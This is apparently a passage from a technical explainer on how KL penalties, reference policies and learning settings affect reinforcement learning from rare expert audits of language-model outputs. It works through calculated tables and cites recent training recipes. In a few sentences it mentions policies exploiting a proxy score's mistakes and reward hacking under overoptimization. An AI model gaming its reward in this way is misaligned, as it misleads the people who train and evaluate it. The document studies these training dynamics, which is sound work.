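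The paper's own method uses a fixed coefficient. It trains the policy to match a target distribution built from the initial model and the estimated advantages. In most tests it controlled the divergence as well as PPO or better, but with a 6-billion-parameter model, PPO with its adaptive controller kept the divergence slightly lower. Because the method replaces PPO's loss as well as its controller, its steadier training can't be attributed to the fixed coefficient alone.

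## Ways to keep audited corrections from being pulled back

To make expert corrections last, a trainer can average over more audits, change which outputs the penalty applies to, hold β steady, move the reference, or weaken the penalty. Unless stated otherwise, the numbers below are calculated from the linear model with r = 1, β = 0.5 and a learning rate of c = 0.04, not measured in training runs.

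### Larger batches and smaller steps

Larger batches and lower learning rates both reduce the ratio cβ/(pB), so each correction overlaps with more of the corrections that follow it. The cost is expert time. If N audits arrive during the 1/(cβ) updates that a correction lasts, the standard deviation of the displacement is about 1/√(2N) of its mean. Getting within 5% of the balance takes about three times as long, or 3N audits:

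| Standard deviation, relative to the mean | Audits during a correction's lifetime | Audits needed to approach the balance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 6 |
| 25% | 8 | 24 |
| 10% | 50 | 150 |
| 5% | 200 | 600 |

These counts include only audits that bear on one behavior. If 300 audits cover ten unrelated behaviors equally, each gets 30, which gives a standard deviation of about 22%.

Averaging the policy's weights over time smooths the final model without slowing training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports keeping such an average, with a decay rate of 0.992 per update, while training InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3. In the example with one output per update and a 1% audit rate, that decay rate would reduce the standard deviation from 2 to about 1.1. The policy that writes the training outputs would still fluctuate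 just as much.

Experiments with frequent rewards give only partial support for larger batches. Ouyang and colleagues tried batches of 64 to 1,024 outputs on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and human evaluators preferred the results from batches of 512. How a batch is divided among prompts also matters. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models on computer terminal tasks, using 256 outputs per batch. In an early experiment, 32 outputs for each of eight prompts limited training collapse better than eight outputs for each of 32 prompts. Audited training could benefit similarly, because more outputs per prompt give each correction a better chance of being reinforced.

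### Waiting for a set number of audits

A trainer can also keep the policy unchanged while outputs accumulate and update it only after a fixed number of audits, such as ten. Every update then contains the same number of audits, so Adam and gradient clipping no longer shrink audited updates while leaving unaudited ones at full size.

But stopping on an audit count biases the average. Suppose the trainer waits for k audits, which takes n outputs, and then averages the audited rewards over those n outputs. The average is (k/n) × (r/p). When the audits happen to arrive early, n is small and the average is very high. A long wait lowers the average by less, and both count as one update. At an audit rate of 1%, the errors are:

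| Audits per update | Average reward when the true score is 1 | Displacement at balance (intended: 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.65 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 1.93 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 2.2 |

The average KL gradient doesn't have this bias, so the penalty ends up too weak relative to the reward. Dividing the summed gradients by the *expected* number of outputs, k/p, fixes this. When k is at least 2, leaving out the last audited output and averaging over the rest also works.

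Accumulating audits leaves few updates when audits are very rare. At an audit rate of 0.1%, ten audits take 10,000 outputs on average, and a budget of 300 audits allows only 30 updates. To approach the balance in 30 updates, each one must close about 10% of the remaining gap, five times as much as at c = 0.04. Such large steps may destabilize language model training. In Ouyang and colleagues' experiments, every run without added pretraining data diverged at learning rates above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶.

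Some training systems already sample until they have a set number of useful outputs. Ivison and colleagues discard any group whose outputs all earned the same reward, and keep sampling until the batch is full. With eight outputs per group and a 1% audit rate, this filter would discard the 92% of groups without an audit. If a KL loss then applied only to the remaining groups, the effective coefficient would fall to about 8% of β, because the filter increases the average reward signal per group but leaves the penalty per group unchanged. Their recipe avoids this problem by setting β to zero.

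### Applying the penalty only to audited outputs

Instead of penalizing every output, the trainer can give the penalty the same 1/p weight as the expert's score. With ρ as the policy's probability of the whole output divided by the reference's, the reward becomes

(r − β log ρ)/p if the expert audits the output, and 0 otherwise

If only audited outputs receive the reward and KL penalty, both divided by the audit probability p, the average reward is p × (r − β log ρ)/p = r − β log ρ, as before, so the intended optimum stays the same. In a batch without an audit, every reward is zero and nothing pulls the policy toward the reference. The average penalty is unchanged because, at p = 1%, each audited output carries a hundred times the usual penalty.

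The KL penalty becomes much noisier. For 1,000-token outputs with an average drift of 10 nats and β = 0.05, its standard deviation rises from 0.22 to about 5.5. The noise in reward minus penalty can still fall, because the penalty now offsets part of the audited reward in the same output. With a true score of 1, the standard deviation of this total falls from about 10 to 5.5. With a true score of 0, there is no reward to offset, and the standard deviation rises from 0.22 to 5.5.

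In the linear model, each audit now closes a fraction cβ/(pB) of the gap between the current displacement and r/β. With one output per update, p = 1% and c = 0.004, that fraction is 0.2. Ten audits bring the displacement from 0 to 1.8, and it then settles at 2 with almost no fluctuation. Under the ordinary penalty, it would keep fluctuating with a standard deviation of 0.63. At c = 0.04 the fraction is 2, so the displacement jumps from 0 to 4 at one audit and back to 0 at the next. This scheme therefore also needs small steps or large batches.

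The noise disappears at the optimum only if the trainer also subtracts the right baseline before dividing by p. At the optimum, r − β log ρ equals β log Z for every output, which is 0.72 in the yes-or-no example. Without the subtraction, an audited output would still receive a reward of 72. The trainer can estimate the baseline from earlier audits. Some noise will remain because real scores vary for reasons that the policy cannot represent.

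Clipping does less damage under this scheme because it shrinks the reward and the penalty together. If all audits of a behavior give the same score, the balance stays at r/β even under tight clipping. If the scores differ, clipping can still shift the balance.

The scheme is unsuitable when a proxy score rewards every output. Between audits, the policy would learn from the proxy without any KL penalty and could exploit the proxy's mistakes. The ordinary KL penalty on every output is safer in that case.

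### Fixing β or slowing the controller

Holding β constant prevents a rare large reward from changing the penalty's strength. Corrections still fade at the usual rate between audits, and the trainer has to try several values of β to find a good one. Because clipping and normalization can shrink the reward but not the penalty, a value that works with frequent rewards may be much too high with rare audits.

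If the trainer needs a KL target, the controller should respond to the average KL over several audit gaps. Zhou's running average gives each new measurement a weight of 10%, so it mostly reflects about the last ten updates. If audits arrive about every 100 updates, a weight of 0.2% would average over roughly five gaps. Lowering the gain in Ziegler's rule from 0.1 to 0.01 also helps. Over a gap of 300 updates, β could then fall by at most 45%, compared with more than 99% at the original gain.

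Limits on β provide a further safeguard. If β must stay between 0.25 and 1, the balance point stays between 1 and 4. A slower controller, however, would barely have time to correct a poor starting value of β in a run of 600 updates. For short runs, it is simpler to choose β in a pilot run and then keep it fixed.

### Resetting the reference

Another way to protect corrections is to replace the reference with a copy of the current policy. The penalty then measures distance from a policy that already includes the corrections made so far, so it no longer pulls them back.

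Each reset also lets the policy move another r/β. If training reaches the balance before every reset, the total displacement in the yes-or-no example goes from 2 to 4 to 6, and the probability of the better answer goes from 88% to 98.2% to 99.8%. After K resets and a return to balance, the policy is where a single run with a coefficient of β/(K + 1) would have ended. The total drift and the optimum therefore depend on how often the trainer resets as well as on β.

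Resets keep errors as well as corrections. If a mistaken audit moves the log-odds by 4 and the trainer resets the reference 50 updates later, about 1.5 of that shift becomes permanent. Timing also affects how much of a correct audit's effect is kept. In the regular 100-update cycle, a reset just after an audit preserves a displacement of 4.6, while one just before the next audit preserves only 0.6. Setting the reference to the policy's average weights over several gaps between audits would make the result depend less on when the reset happens.

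Resetting the reference policy to the current policy also makes an adaptive controller lower β, because the measured divergence drops to zero even though the policy has not changed.

Periodically resetting the reference may help ordinary training. Shah and colleagues cite work by Bartoldson and colleagues in which regular resets could close the performance gap between training with and without a KL penalty. This suggests that a fixed reference can hold back useful learning, but it doesn't show how resets affect training when the policy's recent changes depend on a few noisy scores.

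### A reference that follows the policy

Instead of jumping at each reset, the reference can move gradually. Zhang and Ba update its weights after training steps by

new reference = η × old reference + (1 − η) × policy

where η is slightly below 1. They call this an exponential-moving-average (EMA) anchor. The penalty depends on the lag between the policy and the reference. By their analysis, which treats the gradient and the policy's sensitivity to its parameters as nearly constant, the lag stays stable in the linear model as long as cβ is below 1 + η. The examples here, with cβ = 0.02, are far from that limit.

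Their equations also give the share of a correction that survives. After an audit, the policy moves back toward the reference while the reference moves toward the policy. When they meet, a share

(1 − η)/(1 − η + cβ)

of the audit's effect remains, and no later pull removes it. For a reference that updates at every step, the results are:

| Reference | Share of each audit's effect that is permanent | Average displacement after 600 updates |
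|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0% | 2.0 |
| EMA, η = 0.999 | 5% | 3.0 |
| EMA, η = 0.99 | 33% | 8.9 |
| EMA, η = 0.9 | 83% | 20 |
| No penalty | 100% | 24 |

A fast-moving reference is therefore almost the same as having no penalty. As with resets, the share of a correction that becomes permanent is the same whether or not the audit was right.

Zhang and Ba got their best results with η = 0.99 and a reference update every ten steps, which is roughly equivalent to η = 0.999 with an update every step. On six sets of mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 52.8% with their method and 50.3% with ordinary GRPO. On the seven question-answering datasets, changing only the reference raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average from 31.2% to 34.8%. These results are good evidence that a fixed reference is not always best. But automatic checks scored the outputs in these tasks, so the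 reference followed a policy whose changes mostly reflected reliable rewards. With rare audits, the reference would also follow policy changes caused by noise.

### Penalties toward the previous policy

A penalty toward the policy from just before each update takes this idea to its limit. Suppose each iteration finds the best policy for the latest average reward R̂, minus γ times the divergence from the previous policy. The solution adds R̂/γ to the previous log-odds. After n iterations, the displacement from the original model is

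(R̂₁ + R̂₂ + … + R̂ₙ)/γ

An iteration without an audit adds zero to the sum, so the policy stays where it is. The sum weights every past audit equally, so the noise averages out across iterations, and the relative standard deviation falls to about 10% after 100 audits and about 6% after 300. With a fixed reference and an exact solution at each iteration, the displacement would be R̂ₙ/β, which depends only on the latest batch.

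However, the sum has no balance point. Doubling the iterations doubles the average displacement, so the length of the run determines how far the policy goes. In the linear model, this penalty only sets the learning rate. For example, γ = 25 has the same effect as c = 0.04 with no reference. Like PPO's adaptive penalty, it limits each update but not the total drift.

PPO's clipping implicitly applies a penalty of this kind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports that this penalty greatly slows the policy's drift from its initial version. It also seemed to cause less reward hacking than an explicit penalty toward the initial policy, though the paper does not establish why.

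### A small β or none

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a KL penalty from the reward, with β fixed at 0.02. Human ratings were best with β around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. The policies learned from a reward model, so this experiment does not show that a policy trained on expert scores would need the same penalty.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found less benefit in the same year. The experiments used a large reward model as a stand-in for true quality and trained policies on a smaller one. At a given KL divergence from the initial policy, true quality was the same regardless of the penalty. The penalty only made quality level off sooner, much as stopping the run early would. The paper warns that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

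By 2026, several prominent recipes had dropped the penalty:

- *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a large open model, removes the KL term from reasoning training to speed up improvement. Judge models or automatic evaluation systems decide whether each output succeeded.
- Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot AI, has neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy, according to Lambert.
- TMax, by Ivison and colleagues, is the terminal-agent recipe mentioned earlier, which uses β = 0 because a small penalty lowered the reward.

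Ivison and colleagues report that TMax training runs often collapsed after 300 steps. Larger groups and more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer helped. With more reliable infrastructure for running the tasks, a run that would have collapsed at 300 steps could train smoothly to 1,000. If noise from failed tasks can cause collapses, audit noise plausibly could too.

GLM-5 brings back a form of the KL penalty in its final training stage. Training on one goal after another had weakened skills from earlier stages, so this stage trains the model to match the final checkpoints of those stages. Each token's advantage is the log of the ratio of the earlier checkpoint's probability to the current model's, which gives the same gradient as a token-level KL penalty toward that checkpoint. Because these checkpoints already contain what the model learned in earlier stages, the penalty restores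 those gains instead of erasing them. A trainer with rare audits could try something similar by saving a checkpoint that has passed a careful expert review and using it as the reference from then on.

Other recent experiments support keeping a small penalty. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training collapsed easily without one, and that a β of 0.0001 prevented this. The paper suggests that the cause of the collapse may be specific to its task, reasoning about space from visual input. Zhang and Ba also needed a small positive β to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's weights.

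### Whether these results apply to rare audits

In the recipes without a KL penalty, every or nearly every output receives a reward. Removing the penalty from audited training would stop corrections from fading between audits, but it would also let noise from the audits accumulate.

Consider the earlier example with 100 noisy directions, 64 outputs per update, an audit rate of 0.1% and a learning rate of 0.01. The table separates the drift that comes from the expert's scores from the drift that comes from noise:

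| Setting | Updates | Useful displacement | KL from useful change, in nats | KL from noise, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.125 | 600 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 6.1 |
| β = 0 | 600 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 11.7 |
| β = 0, learning rate 30% lower | 600 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| β = 0.125 | 6,000 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| β = 0 | 6,000 | 60 | 450 | 117 |

The approximation is inaccurate for the largest values, but they show that drift without a penalty has no limit. If an expert scored every output, this model would have no audit noise, and the last column would be all zeros.

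In a short run, a lower learning rate can do about as well as the penalty. This resembles the early-stopping result from 2022 and supports dropping the penalty when the audit budget allows only a few hundred updates. In a long run, the penalty limits the noise, while a lower learning rate only delays it. The 2026 recipes therefore offer some support for β = 0 in short audited runs, but much less in long ones.

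Careful expert audits, like good automatic checks, are hard to exploit, so a KL penalty is less necessary. But a judge model flagged 76.4% of the original TMax tasks because their automatic checks were too weak to enforce a correct solution. Repairs and the removal of other faulty tasks raised the trained 9-billion-parameter model's score on a terminal benchmark from 59.8% to 65.6%, without any KL penalty. A trainer with a limited budget may therefore do better to improve the audits than to tune β.

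### The case for keeping the pull

The penalty removes the effects of isolated mistakes. Suppose an expert approves a medical summary without noticing a wrong dosage, and the update moves the log-odds by 4. With β = 0.5, only 13% of that shift remains after 100 updates. Without a penalty, the shift remains until other audits counteract it, which may never happen if the mistake affected something experts rarely notice, such as an odd phrase in the summary. Valid corrections fade just as fast, so the penalty helps only when valid corrections recur and mistakes do not.

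A KL penalty on every output also limits changes to the policy's answers on prompts that no expert checks, and it takes no extra expert time. With 300 audits and 10,000 prompts, at least 97% of the prompts are never audited, yet every update can change the answers to all of them. Lambert describes an experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues in which KL drift on a new task closely predicted how much a model forgot of its earlier skills (R² = 0.96). Shenfeld and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model even without a penalty, which may help explain why recipes with β = 0 work. Audit noise could weaken that tendency, because it moves the policy in directions that the task does not require.

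But limiting KL divergence does not protect every skill. Ouyang and colleagues raised β to 2, a hundred times their usual value, which significantly lowered the reward and still did not repair the model's losses on reading-comprehension benchmarks. Mixing in examples from the original pretraining data worked much better, though it doubled the training time. If a trainer knows which skills are at risk, training on examples of them protects them more directly than a strong KL penalty does.

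A strong pull is easiest to justify in a long run, or when a proxy score rewards every output between audits. If unaudited outputs earn nothing and the run is short, a small fixed β and low learning rate should lose less of what the experts taught. The next table compares the remedies:

| Remedy | Do corrections still fade between audits? | Effect on audit noise | Does β keep its intended meaning? | Main cost |
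|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger batches or smaller steps | Less between one audit and the next | Reduces it | Yes | More audits or slower learning |
| Waiting for several audits | Less between one audit and the next | Reduces it | Yes, if the average is corrected | Few updates |
| Penalty on audited outputs only | No | Can reduce it near the balance | Yes | Noisier KL term, no restraint between audits |
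| Fixed β | Yes | None, but β no longer reacts to it | Yes | Finding a good value |
| Slow controller with limits | Yes | Little, but β reacts less to it | No, the KL target sets the balance | Slow to correct a poor β |
| Reference resets | Only until the next reset | Makes some of it permanent | No | Keeps mistakes, no fixed optimum |
| EMA reference | Partly | Makes some of it permanent | No | Keeps part of every mistake |
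| Penalty toward the previous policy | No | Averages it over all audits | No | No limit on total drift |
| β = 0 | No | Lets it accumulate | No penalty remains | Mistakes persist, and collapse may be more likely |
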